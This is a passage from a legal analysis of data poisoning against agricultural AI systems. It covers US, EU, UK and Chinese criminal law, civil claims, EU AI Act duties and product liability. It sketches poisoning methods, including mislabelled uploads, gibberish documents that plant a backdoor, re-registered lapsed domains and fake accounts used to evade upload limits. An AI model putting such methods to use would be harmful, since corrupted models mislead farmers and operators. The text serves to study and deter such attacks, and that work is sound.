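Most offences in the Act involve getting into a computer without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* also lists the offence of knowingly damaging a computer by sending it a program, information, code or command, under section 1030(a)(5)(A). This offence suits poisoning best because a poisoner is often allowed to send data to the system. A prosecutor has to prove each part of the offence, as set out in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

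The defendant must have knowingly caused a transmission. The Act doesn't define "transmission", but *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) reports that courts have accepted transmissions over the internet and by USB stick. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court accepted a radio signal that jammed police and emergency communications. An uploaded photo easily qualifies because the Act covers "information" as well as code and commands.

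The defendant must also have intended to cause damage. A farmer who exaggerates crop losses only to get drought relief probably lacks this intent. Two neighbouring offences, (a)(5)(B) and (C), don't require it, but they apply only to people who accessed the computer without authorisation. (B) covers those who recklessly cause damage, and (C) covers those who cause both damage and loss.

Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. A poisoned model usually stays available, so a prosecutor would argue that its integrity was impaired. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a ruling that damage includes any reduction in the completeness or usability of data. On that view, deleting one district's photos also counts as damage.

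The damage must be to a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. The definition includes computers abroad if their use affects US commerce.

Finally, the defendant must have caused the damage "without authorization". A company that hires a tester to poison its own model has authorised the damage. Permission to use a system is not the same as permission to damage it, so the offence can apply to employees and registered users as well as outsiders.

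### When the offence becomes serious

The maximum prison term depends mainly on the harm.

| Result of an offence under (a)(5)(A) | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| None of the harms below | 1 year |
| Losses of at least $5,000 within a year | 10 years |
| A change, or possible change, to someone's medical diagnosis or treatment | 10 years |
| Physical injury, or a threat to public health or safety | 10 years |
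| Damage to a federal computer used for justice, defence or national security | 10 years |
| Damage to ten or more protected computers within a year | 10 years |
| Serious bodily injury that the offender attempted, or caused knowingly or recklessly | 20 years |
| Death that the offender attempted, or caused knowingly or recklessly | Life |

A second conviction under the Act also raises the maximum to 20 years. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties, so a poisoner can still face prosecution if the operator catches the photos before training.

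Under these rules, someone who poisons a diagnostic model faces the ten-year maximum if the poisoning could have changed even one patient's treatment. For a yield model, the prosecutor will probably have to show $5,000 in losses to reach the same maximum, though false advice on pesticide doses might qualify instead as a threat to public health.

Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the data. Suppose a ministry finds false plots in its yield records. Its staff spend 60 hours at $50 an hour searching the records, inspectors visit ten plots at $100 each, and retraining and testing the model cost $1,500. The total is $5,500, just over the threshold.

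The roughly $22,400 that the farmer in the nitrogen example lost by following poisoned advice may not count toward that total. The definition covers lost revenue and other knock-on costs when they result from an interruption of service, and a poisoned model keeps running. A prosecutor could reply that the definition begins with "any reasonable cost to any victim", and that the costs listed after it are only examples.

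### Three test cases

The table applies the offence to three people whose false data reaches an AI model.

| Element | Hacker who alters a farm database | Registered contributor who uploads false photos | Person who posts falsehoods on their own website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing transmission | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Intent to damage | Usually clear from the act | Depends on the motive | Hard to prove |
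| Damage to data or a system | Yes | Probably | Only if the text changes a model |
| No authorisation for the damage | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

### A hacker who alters a farm database

Suppose a hacker logs in to a cooperative's database with a field officer's stolen password and changes 500 labels from "common rust" to "healthy". The offence is complete once the labels change, even if nobody trains a model on them, so the prosecutor doesn't have to explain machine learning to a jury. If the hacker claims not to have intended damage, offences based on unauthorised access still apply.

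Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) similarly conclude in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker commits a straightforward violation by intercepting and altering a pretrained model while a developer is downloading it.

The case is harder if the field officer falsifies the labels personally. Section 1030(a)(2) punishes people who exceed their authorised access and obtain information, but for years courts disagreed about what exceeding access meant. Federal appeals courts in four regions held that employees exceeded their access by using it for an improper purpose. Courts in three other regions held that employees did so only if they reached information that was off limits to them altogether.

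The Supreme Court settled most of this disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who searched a police database to sell what he found. The Court chose the narrow reading, as the 2020 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, describes the Court's test as "gates up-or-down", meaning that the question is whether a barrier keeps the person out of that part of the system. The Court left open whether a written policy can count as a barrier.

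A field officer whose login allows edits to one district's labels therefore probably doesn't exceed their authorized access by falsifying those labels, whatever the motive. Section (a)(5)(A) is the more promising charge in that case because it is based on damage. An officer who gets around a block on another district's records could face both charges, so the access limits described earlier help prosecutors as well as making tampering harder.

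### A registered contributor who uploads false photos

Suppose a fungicide dealer opens an account on a crop disease app and uploads 40 photos of healthy leaves labelled "common rust", hoping the app will recommend his product more often. The app invites uploads, so he hasn't broken in. The legal question is whether he has damaged the app without authorisation.

Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2020 that poisoning a commercial AI model through user feedback can be a prima facie violation of section (a)(5)(A) of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, meaning that the facts establish the offence unless the defendant can rebut them. Their example is a paid image-recognition service that retrains on its users' feedback. The attacker has a genuine account but can't reach the training data directly and doesn't know the algorithm. The terms of service, modelled on Google's, forbid users to interfere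 with the service. They reasoned that the user knowingly sends the false data, and that corrupting the model very likely impairs its integrity.

They concluded that evasion, unlike poisoning, would not cause damage in the legal sense, because it changes neither the model nor its data. According to SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg*, they took the same view at the Black Hat security conference, where they discussed four kinds of attack and said that only poisoning would cause such damage.

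The 2018 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues is more cautious. It considers an attack on a medical data set that changed the recommended dose for a tenth of patients by 359%, and calls a violation plausible, with the poisoned records as the "code" that caused the damage. It finds the law less clear for open-ended systems that learn from interaction, such as the Tay chatbot. Nobody had defined which remarks Tay should learn from, so it is hard to say when an ordinary message becomes malicious or when the chatbot counts as damaged.

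In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) doubt that the Act clearly applies even to deliberate poisoning. In their example, a start-up trains a model to judge whether borrowers are cautious, using pictures of behaviour that internet users submit and rate for risk. A group of teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures and rate them all as cautious. One of them, whose social network page is full of skateboarding pictures, gets a loan and later defaults.

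A prosecutor could argue that the teenagers exploited a flaw to hide a false rule in the model, while the defence could say that they did only what the start-up invited them to do. Calo and colleagues compare them with the defendant in *United States v. Kane*, who won money from an electronic poker machine by pressing its buttons in an order that triggered a software fault. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the Act because Kane had not bypassed any security measure. The ruling is unpublished, so it has little weight as a precedent.

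The fungicide dealer has a weaker defence than the teenagers. An agronomist can establish that a leaf has no rust, whereas the risk of skateboarding is partly a matter of opinion. An app that collects labelled leaves also has a much narrower purpose than Tay. The dealer's strongest argument is that the operator authorised his uploads. An operator could weaken this argument with terms that allow contributors to submit only genuine photos with labels they believe to be true. A personal warning would probably weaken it more. In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the court found a violation after Power's founder ignored a letter telling him to stop sending automated messages to Facebook users.

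The number of uploads may matter too. Courts have found damage when people made systems harder to use by sending thousands of emails to one address or large numbers of calls and messages to a business. If the dealer invents 20 farms to get around a limit on uploads per farm, he also comes closer to bypassing a security measure, which Calo and colleagues consider clearly covered by the law.

Proving the effect on the model could be difficult. In the nitrogen example with 50 true plots and ten false ones, removing any single false record left the bad advice unchanged. If ten people had each sent one record, each could say the advice would still have been wrong without theirs. The prosecutor could avoid this problem by arguing that the false records themselves impair the data, or by proving that the ten conspired.

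The Act has no exception for research, as Calo and colleagues point out, although US copy-protection law has one for encryption research. A security researcher who uploads poisoned photos to a live farm app, even to show that it is vulnerable, could face a lawsuit from the operator. Getting written permission or testing a private copy is much safer.

### A person who posts falsehoods on their own website

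Suppose a man who sells garlic spray writes on his website that it cures grey leaf spot, and a developer's program copies the page into a chatbot's training data. His server sends the page only because the developer's program requests it. He probably wrote the claim to mislead customers, so intent to damage a computer would be hard to prove. He also never agreed to any terms with the developer, which chose to collect the page.

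Calo and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a defaced stop sign that misleads a driverless car. They think it is a stretch to say that someone who slightly changes an object that a sensor happens to see is transmitting code or information. The law on attempts raises a further problem. If defacing a sign were an offence, the person who did it might count as attempting to attack every passing car, and someone who publishes a false page might likewise count as attempting to attack every developer that copies it.

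In the United States, a person who poisons data could also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech as a defence. Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance (2023), in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, note that it covers much false speech, including many lies about history and the social sciences, but not defamation. They suggest that a threat to public safety or national security might justify further limits.

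Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes inventing a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. They probably found the page by searching the web, since a day is too short to train and release a new model, so this wasn't training data poisoning. The joke doesn't appear to be a crime, but someone could use the same method to spread a false pesticide dose.

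Some pages would provide better evidence of intent, such as the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, which are of no use to a human reader. Someone who buys a lapsed web address because it appears in a public list of training images, and then changes the pictures there, would also have trouble explaining the purchase. SoylentNews' *is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, a repost of a 2026 article, calls the legal status of poisoning by individuals "less clear" than the duties of developers and says that US or UK computer misuse laws may apply.

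### Computer crime laws in other countries

Many countries base their cybercrime laws on the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001. Calo and colleagues mention its offence of illegal access, but its articles on interference with data and systems are more relevant to poisoning. The EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to include similar offences in their own laws.

| Law | Altering or deleting stored records | Adding false records |
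|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, articles 4 and 5 | Covered | Clearly covered only if it seriously hinders the system |
| EU Directive 2013/40, articles 4 and 5 | Covered, except minor cases | Clearly covered only if it seriously hinders or interrupts the system |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | Covered | Covered if the act is unauthorised and the other conditions apply |
| China's Criminal Law, article 286 | Covered if the consequences are serious | Covered if the consequences are serious |

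The treaty and the directive both prohibit damaging, deleting or altering data "without right", but neither lists adding data. Their separate offences against systems cover inputting data, but only where it seriously hinders the system, and a disease app that gives wrong answers still runs normally. A prosecutor could argue that new records alter the data set as a whole, or that they lead to changes in the model's parameters. The defence would reply that the developer's own training program changed the parameters. The case against a contributor is therefore less certain under these texts than under the US Act, which defines damage broadly.

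The British offence fits poisoning better. It covers an unauthorised act by someone who knows it is unauthorised and who intends to impair, or is reckless about impairing, the operation of a program or the reliability of data. False labels make data less reliable, and recklessness is easier to prove than intent. The prosecutor must still show that the upload was unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court held that a company's consent to receive email did not extend to a flood of messages sent to disrupt its system. A court could similarly hold that an app operator who accepts photos does not consent to deliberately false ones.

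Article 286 of China's Criminal Law expressly covers adding data to a computer system, as well as deleting or altering it. To be a crime, the act must violate state regulations and have serious consequences. The best-known Chinese precedent on falsified measurements interprets the article broadly.

In 2016, local environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air intake of an official monitoring station with cotton yarn, so the station recorded cleaner air than people were breathing and automatically sent those readings to the national monitoring centre. A court convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court published the decision as Guiding Case 104, which other Chinese courts should consult in similar cases. Under its rule, an air-quality monitoring system is a computer information system, and blocking its sampler counts as damaging it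 if the data become seriously distorted.

The officials in the Xi'an case didn't need to change any stored data or software. Their method was similar to putting a soil probe in a bucket of water. Chinese prosecutors could apply the same reasoning to someone who wets the soil around a ministry's probes, if the consequences were serious enough. The case did not involve training an AI model, so it doesn't settle whether a model's later error would count as a serious consequence.

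### Laws against the false report itself

Some laws punish a false statement whether or not it affects a computer. In the United States, 7 U.S.C. 13 makes it a crime to knowingly send false crop or market reports between states that affect or tend to affect the price of a commodity. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove unauthorised access, damage to data or any effect on a model.

This law would cover a grain trader who tries to raise the price of maize by sending a national forecasting service invented yields for hundreds of fields. It could also apply to an attacker who publishes invented records of foot-and-mouth disease, since the news would affect cattle prices. It would probably not cover the fungicide dealer, because one mislabelled photo in a diagnosis app is very unlikely to affect a commodity price. But he is acting for money, and Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2018 that people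 who manipulate AI systems for gain could face charges of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat others out of money or property.

US law prohibits knowingly making a false statement to influence the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, the government body behind subsidised crop insurance. Prosecutors often pursue insurance fraud. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Department of Justice Prosecutions* lists five announcements of convictions or sentences from 2024 alone.

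One of them concerns the closest American parallel to Xi'an. Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, farmers from Springfield, Colorado, had insurance that paid out when less rain fell than usual. According to FOX Weather's *Colorado ranchers get prison time, millions in fines*, they interfered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. They cut the wires of automatic gauges, tipped over collecting buckets, covered other gauges with pie pans and farm discs, and plugged one with silicone. Federal weather agencies used some of the gauges for official records.

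Both men pleaded guilty. FreshFruitPortal's *Colorado farmers face prison time, $6.5M settlement in insurance fraud case* reports that Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six. They had to pay $3.1 million in restitution and another $3.5 million to settle civil claims. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, 2024) gives the total as more than $6.5 million.

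The civil part of the case relied on two laws. The False Claims Act imposes penalties for certain frauds on the federal government, as Insurance Journal's *Colorado Farmers Must Pay $6.5M for Defrauding Federal Crop Insurance Programs* (2024) explains. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act penalises false reports meant to influence the crop insurance body. Neither law requires a court to decide whether a rain gauge is a computer or whether using a pie pan to tamper with it counts as a transmission.

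The fraud could still have damaged a model. Suppose a field received 380 mm of rain and yielded 3 tonnes per hectare, but a covered gauge recorded 250 mm. A yield model trained on that record would associate 250 mm of rain with 3 tonnes, and its forecast would be too high in the next real drought. The prosecution was about insurance money, and there is no sign that anyone trained a model on the false readings.

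Fraud law is the simplest way to prosecute someone who falsifies farm data for a payment. It is less useful against someone who poisons data to discredit a ministry or ruin a rival's research, and makes no money from it. Prosecutors would then have to rely more on computer crime laws, or on property damage laws if the person breaks a sensor.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly known criminal law or prosecution that expressly names AI data poisoning. The latest American proposal on attacks against AI models concerns distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, leaving the original unchanged. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes the bill, which would have NIST develop guidance against these attacks.

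### Civil claims against the poisoner

Victims can also sue, and they usually face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation seek compensation and an injunction, a court order to stop. The violation must involve one of the first five harms that carry a ten-year maximum in the table above, such as $5,000 in losses. Damage to ten computers is not enough on its own. If the only harm is such financial loss, the court can award only economic damages.

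The victim has to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The discovery date matters because poisoning can go unnoticed for a long time. If someone uploads false records in March 2025 and the operator discovers the damage in June 2026, the operator has until June 2028 to sue.

Contract law is often simpler to use against registered contributors. The operator has to show that the fungicide dealer accepted terms forbidding false uploads and broke them, but not that he damaged a computer. SC Media reported that a well-written agreement could cover any of the attacks discussed at the Black Hat talk. Siva Kumar and colleagues also mention a claim for tortious interference, or wrongfully disrupting someone else's contracts or business. Contract law doesn't help against a hacker who never accepted any terms, and the operator may not recover much money. In the ByteDance dispute,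 the trial court's award for breach of contract was a small fraction of what the company had claimed.

Farmers who followed a poisoned model's bad advice usually have no contract with the person who poisoned the data, so they would have to rely on tort law, which doesn't require one. Tomlinson and colleagues review the possible claims but don't report a successful lawsuit over poisoned training data, so their article is better evidence of what lawyers could argue than of what courts would accept. They wrote it with substantial help from ChatGPT and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work.

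To win a fraud claim, a farmer must prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement about something important and intended others to rely on it. The farmer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered harm as a result. Reliance is difficult to prove here because the farmer followed the app's advice and never saw the dealer's false labels. A court would have to accept that the dealer deceived farmers through the model. Emails about increasing sales through the app would help, as would a test showing that the advice changes when the developer retrains the model without the dealer's photos.

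Nuisance law protects people from unreasonable interference with the use or enjoyment of their property. Tomlinson and colleagues compare poisoned data to a distant neighbour's giant loudspeaker, and accurate information to the birdsong that someone living in a cabin can no longer enjoy because of the noise. The comparison is strained, because private nuisance traditionally protects the use of land, and a farmer who receives bad advice can still use the field. They concede that the fit is imperfect, but point out that a successful claim could bring an injunction requiring the poisoner to stop or to repair the damage.

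Defamation covers false statements that harm a reputation. Suppose a seed company plants text claiming that a rival's maize poisons cattle, and a farm chatbot starts repeating the claim. The rival could sue over the planted text if other people read it. Suing over the chatbot's answers would be harder, because the rival would have to connect them to the planted text. Defamation doesn't help a farmer who was given the wrong fertiliser dose by a chatbot, because that advice damages nobody's reputation.

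The article also covers several less promising claims. Conversion, a claim for interference with someone's property, traditionally applies to physical objects, although some courts have extended it to electronic property. Misappropriation, the unauthorised use of another person's property or ideas for gain, generally has to accompany another claim. Privacy law might apply if an attacker added farmers' private records to a training set and the model revealed them.

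To fill the gaps, Tomlinson and colleagues propose a new claim called "data defamation". The victim would have to prove that someone deliberately put false or defamatory information into a training set, that a developer trained a model on that set, that the model's answers contained such information, and that those answers caused harm. Unlike ordinary defamation, this could cover false crop yield figures as well as attacks on a person's reputation. It would also let farmers directly sue a poisoner with whom they had no dealings.

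The proposal would not solve the problem of tracing a harmful answer to particular records, which is especially difficult for models trained on billions of web pages. Its scope is also uncertain. Tomlinson and colleagues include selective omission as a form of data defamation, and they list persuasive language and framing among the ways to skew a training set. Campaigners and advertisers routinely use these methods. A law that covered them could make people liable for one-sided opinions that a developer had copied without asking, and American courts would probably strike it down on free speech grounds. A law limited to statements of fact that the author knew to be false and intended a model to learn would be more likely to survive.

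All of these claims require the victim to identify the poisoner. An account tied to a registered farm, a signed sensor reading or a preserved change log may make this possible, but an anonymous upload or a comment posted by an automated program may be impossible to trace. If the poisoner is unknown, abroad or unable to pay, the farmer's only realistic claim may be against the system's operator or developer.

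## Duties and liability of those who build and run the systems

The ministries, cooperatives and companies behind an AI system are usually easier to find than the person who poisoned its data, and more likely to have money or insurance. Regulators can make them protect their training data, and people who suffer a loss can sue them. The most specific rules are European, but the best known, the EU AI Act, leaves out most farm systems.

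### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act puts its strictest duties on developers of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10, they must document where their training and testing data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it, and must look for gaps and biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from planted records, so a developer who never checked the labels could breach it in either case. A developer who filters too strictly could also breach it if the remaining data no longer represents the people the system serves.

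Article 15(5) requires developers, "where appropriate", to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or tamper with pre-trained components, according to the wording published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. NIST uses "model poisoning" for falsified model updates.

Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, points out that Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". A registered farmer who uploads false photos is authorised to upload, and an employee isn't a third party. A developer could therefore argue that the duty doesn't cover either of them. The argument looks weak because the passage on data poisoning refers to attacks on the training data in general, but no court has ruled on the question.

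The words "where appropriate" will probably cause more disputes. Security measures have to suit the system's risks and circumstances, so a regulator would expect less of a small yield model than of a hospital's diagnostic system. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a defence is good enough. Cinà and colleagues found in 2022 that unsolved problems were holding back methods and benchmarks for testing models against poisoning. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues had already asked researchers to develop open benchmarks and to design systems so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. Official standards should eventually help, since a developer who follows them can presume it complies with the Act.

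Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have had to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty doesn't mention poisoning, although the Act's preamble mentions securing data sets as one form of protection. A cooperative that builds its adviser on a small downloaded model doesn't benefit from this duty.

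### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For example, if a bank starts using a model in October 2027 to decide on loans to individual farmers, the model's developer may never have to comply if the design stays the same. A developer that retrains the model each year on new records could argue that the design hasn't changed, even though poisoned records could enter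 with each retraining. The regulation doesn't specify whether such retraining counts as a change of design.

### Which farm systems are high-risk

Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex III does not list agriculture. Its critical infrastructure entry covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food.

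An ordinary crop-advice chatbot, disease app or harvest forecast is therefore not high-risk. The chatbot must tell users they are dealing with AI, and its operator must help staff learn about AI, but Articles 10 and 15 don't apply. A developer could send false fertiliser advice to thousands of farms without breaching either article.

Subsidy checks are harder to classify. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for "essential public assistance benefits and services". The preamble's examples include health care, social security and housing assistance. A payment per hectare to a farming company doesn't fit, partly because the company isn't an individual. Emergency drought aid for a family with no other income comes much closer. A system that only prepares files for an official may be exempt, but not if it builds profiles of individuals. Paul,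 Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. The final version may settle some of these cases.

AI in a machine can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside safety assessment. A camera that stops a weeding robot when somebody steps in front of it is a safety component. Software that identifies weeds usually isn't, because the amended Act excludes features that only improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

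Articles 10 and 15 no longer apply directly, even to the camera. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, like tractors before it, into the group of products governed mainly by their own safety laws. The Commission must add matching AI requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028, to the Machinery Regulation. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a page by the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP, the general health and safety requirements still apply until then, but official AI standards for machinery are not yet available.

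| System | Do Articles 10 and 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Crop-advice chatbot, disease app or harvest forecast | No |
| Crop insurance pricing | No, since Annex III names only life and health insurance |
| Credit checks on individual farmers | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Essential public assistance for individuals | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Ordinary farm subsidies | Probably not, but the wording leaves room for dispute |
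| Safety component of a public water supply | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Safety camera on a weeding robot | Not directly; similar machinery rules by August 2028 |
| Safety component of a tractor | Not directly; tractor rules must take them into account |

### The farmer's claim in negligence

The farmer in the nitrogen example followed a poisoned model's recommendation to apply no fertiliser and lost about $22,400 on 40 hectares. If the advice came from a cooperative's app, he could sue the cooperative for negligence. He would have to prove that it owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused his loss. These rules differ from country to country. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier to prove when they involve AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

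The farmer's first difficulty in claiming compensation is that nothing he owned was damaged. He harvested less than he could have, which lawyers call pure economic loss, and many legal systems restrict claims for it. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), English courts have allowed claims for careless advice if the adviser took responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relied on it. A cooperative that recommends a dose for a member's own field is closer to meeting these conditions than a public chatbot that answers anyone's questions.

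To prove carelessness, the farmer could compare the cooperative's safeguards with the published advice of the NSA and its partners. That advice is voluntary, so ignoring it isn't automatically negligent, but a judge could treat it as evidence of what a careful operator does. American courts also sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of harm and L its size.

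If the app serves 100 farms like this one, L is $2.24 million. Signing records, limiting uploads and keeping logs, at a total of $11,200 a year, would then be worth the money if they reduced the yearly chance of such an event by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can say whether they would, because there is no confirmed poisoning of a farm model from which to estimate the chance. The farmer has a better case if the cooperative skipped precautions that cost almost nothing, such as keeping a dated copy of the reviewed data. His best case may be that the cooperative kept sending the advice after several agronomists had told it the advice was wrong, which could be careless whatever the state of its security.

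The farmer must then show that the false records caused his loss. The developer can test this by retraining the model without those records, but the farmer doesn't have the data. He must also show that he received the advice and followed it. The cooperative may argue that an experienced grower should have questioned a recommendation of no nitrogen. If a court put a quarter of the blame on him, his compensation would fall to $16,800.

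### Contract terms

Most apps' terms state that the advice is for information only and that the company accepts no liability. EU law on unfair contract terms protects consumers, but farmers who use an app for their business don't count as consumers. National law may still help them.

In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), an English farming company had paid about £200 for cabbage seed that produced a worthless crop and a loss of about £61,000. The seed company's terms limited its liability to replacing the seed or refunding the price. The House of Lords found this limit unreasonable and refused to enforce it, partly because the seller could have insured against such claims without raising its prices much. A court might be more lenient towards a small cooperative that runs a free app.

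Contracts also determine who pays in the end. A cooperative that compensates its members can try to recover the money from the company that built the app, if their contract allows it. The cooperative should negotiate that right before buying the system, along with access to the training records it would need as evidence.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anybody was careless. It covers products marketed or first used from 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

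The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes AI systems used over the internet, and that their developers count as manufacturers. A ministry or cooperative that puts its own name on an app can also count as a manufacturer. Supplying a product for free is no defence if this is part of a commercial activity, and the preamble treats the supply of products made for publicly funded services as commercial activity.

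The directive doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But if a company's commercial app includes a free model that contains a backdoor, the company is liable for the resulting damage as if the model were its own.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider security requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after release. A developer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product was released. That defence fails if the defect comes from software still under the developer's control, as it would if the developer retrained its app on poisoned photos.

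The attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability. Article 13 sets this rule for third parties in general, and the preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective. Proof of poor security would help, but dangerously wrong pesticide advice may be enough by itself.

The developer's strongest defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could apply to a well-hidden backdoor. A court would consider the most advanced knowledge available, not just what the developer knew. Member states can abolish the defence for certain products.

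Proof is easier than in an ordinary negligence case. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence such as logs and training records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Developers can't exclude liability in their terms, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. According to heise online's *Software providers beware*, the directive also ends the old €500 deduction from property claims and the €85 million cap on liability for death and injury.

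Farmers benefit less than consumers, however, because of the kinds of loss that the directive covers.

| Result of poisoned advice | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A farmer becomes ill after mixing a pesticide at the wrong strength | Yes, if a defect caused the illness |
| The pesticide kills maize grown only for sale | No, because the farmer uses it only professionally |
| It kills a plot that feeds the family and supplies a market | Probably, as property with mixed use |
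| Too little nitrogen reduces the harvest | No, if the loss is purely financial |
| False records corrupt a cooperative's photo collection | No, because the data has a professional use |

What counts as the product will also be disputed. Under the preamble, information isn't a product, so the content of an e-book, for example, is outside the rules. A chatbot developer could argue that a false pesticide dose is information, while a sick farmer could reply that the defective product is the AI system that produced it. This question doesn't arise for the farmer who lost $22,400, because his loss was purely financial. He has to rely on negligence or contract law.

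### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 15(5). *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that security requirements cover certain areas, including health data, financial information, critical infrastructure and software that the federal government buys. Negligence, product liability and contract law also apply to AI, but the paper finds that almost no case produces a clear ruling on liability for security failings. It recommends extending existing cybersecurity law to AI weaknesses instead of writing separate rules.

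It lists three obstacles, all of which would affect the farmer. Courts may find that the developer owed him no duty of care. The economic loss rule often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a court could treat a small harvest as such a loss. The app's terms may also disclaim any warranty.

Product liability is uncertain because American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher wasn't liable for the content of a mushroom guide after two people became seriously ill from relying on it to choose mushrooms to eat. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over defects in its app, rather than the ideas it expressed. A farmer with pesticide poisoning would try to argue that the app he used had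 a design defect, for instance that it never checked doses against the official register.

Suing a federal agency would be harder still. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the government for negligence, excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation, which courts take to include careless statements as well as lies. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a local agent had told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was insured, but the regulations didn't cover it. After a drought destroyed the wheat, the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay.

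### Crop insurance and public compensation

Crop insurance won't normally cover the loss either. The main US federal policies pay for unavoidable losses from natural causes, such as drought, hail or disease. They exclude losses caused by failing to follow good farming practice.

Suppose the farmer's policy guarantees 75% of his normal 8 tonnes per hectare, or 6 tonnes, and he harvests 4. If drought caused the shortfall, the insurer would pay for 2 tonnes per hectare, which at $200 a tonne comes to $16,000 on 40 hectares. If missing nitrogen caused it, the insurer would pay nothing. The farmer could argue that following his cooperative's advice was good practice, but the loss would still lack the natural cause needed for coverage.

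The Product Liability Directive allows member states to compensate people, preferably without using public money, when they can't recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. This provision applies only to damage that the directive covers, which excludes damage to commercial crops. Ordinary disaster aid is mostly for losses from weather, disease and pests.

A government could create a separate fund for people harmed by advice from poisoned public AI systems. It would have to decide whether to pay for accidental errors too, since a farmer loses the same amount either way and investigators may never establish whether poisoning caused the error.

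### Incident reporting

Several laws require organisations to report security failures, but most were not written for farm advice.

| Law | Who must report | Main deadline | Effect on farm systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or sooner for the worst incidents | Excludes ordinary advice apps |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, and central government bodies | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Includes large food processors and wholesalers, but not ordinary farms |
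| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Can include sensors and apps |
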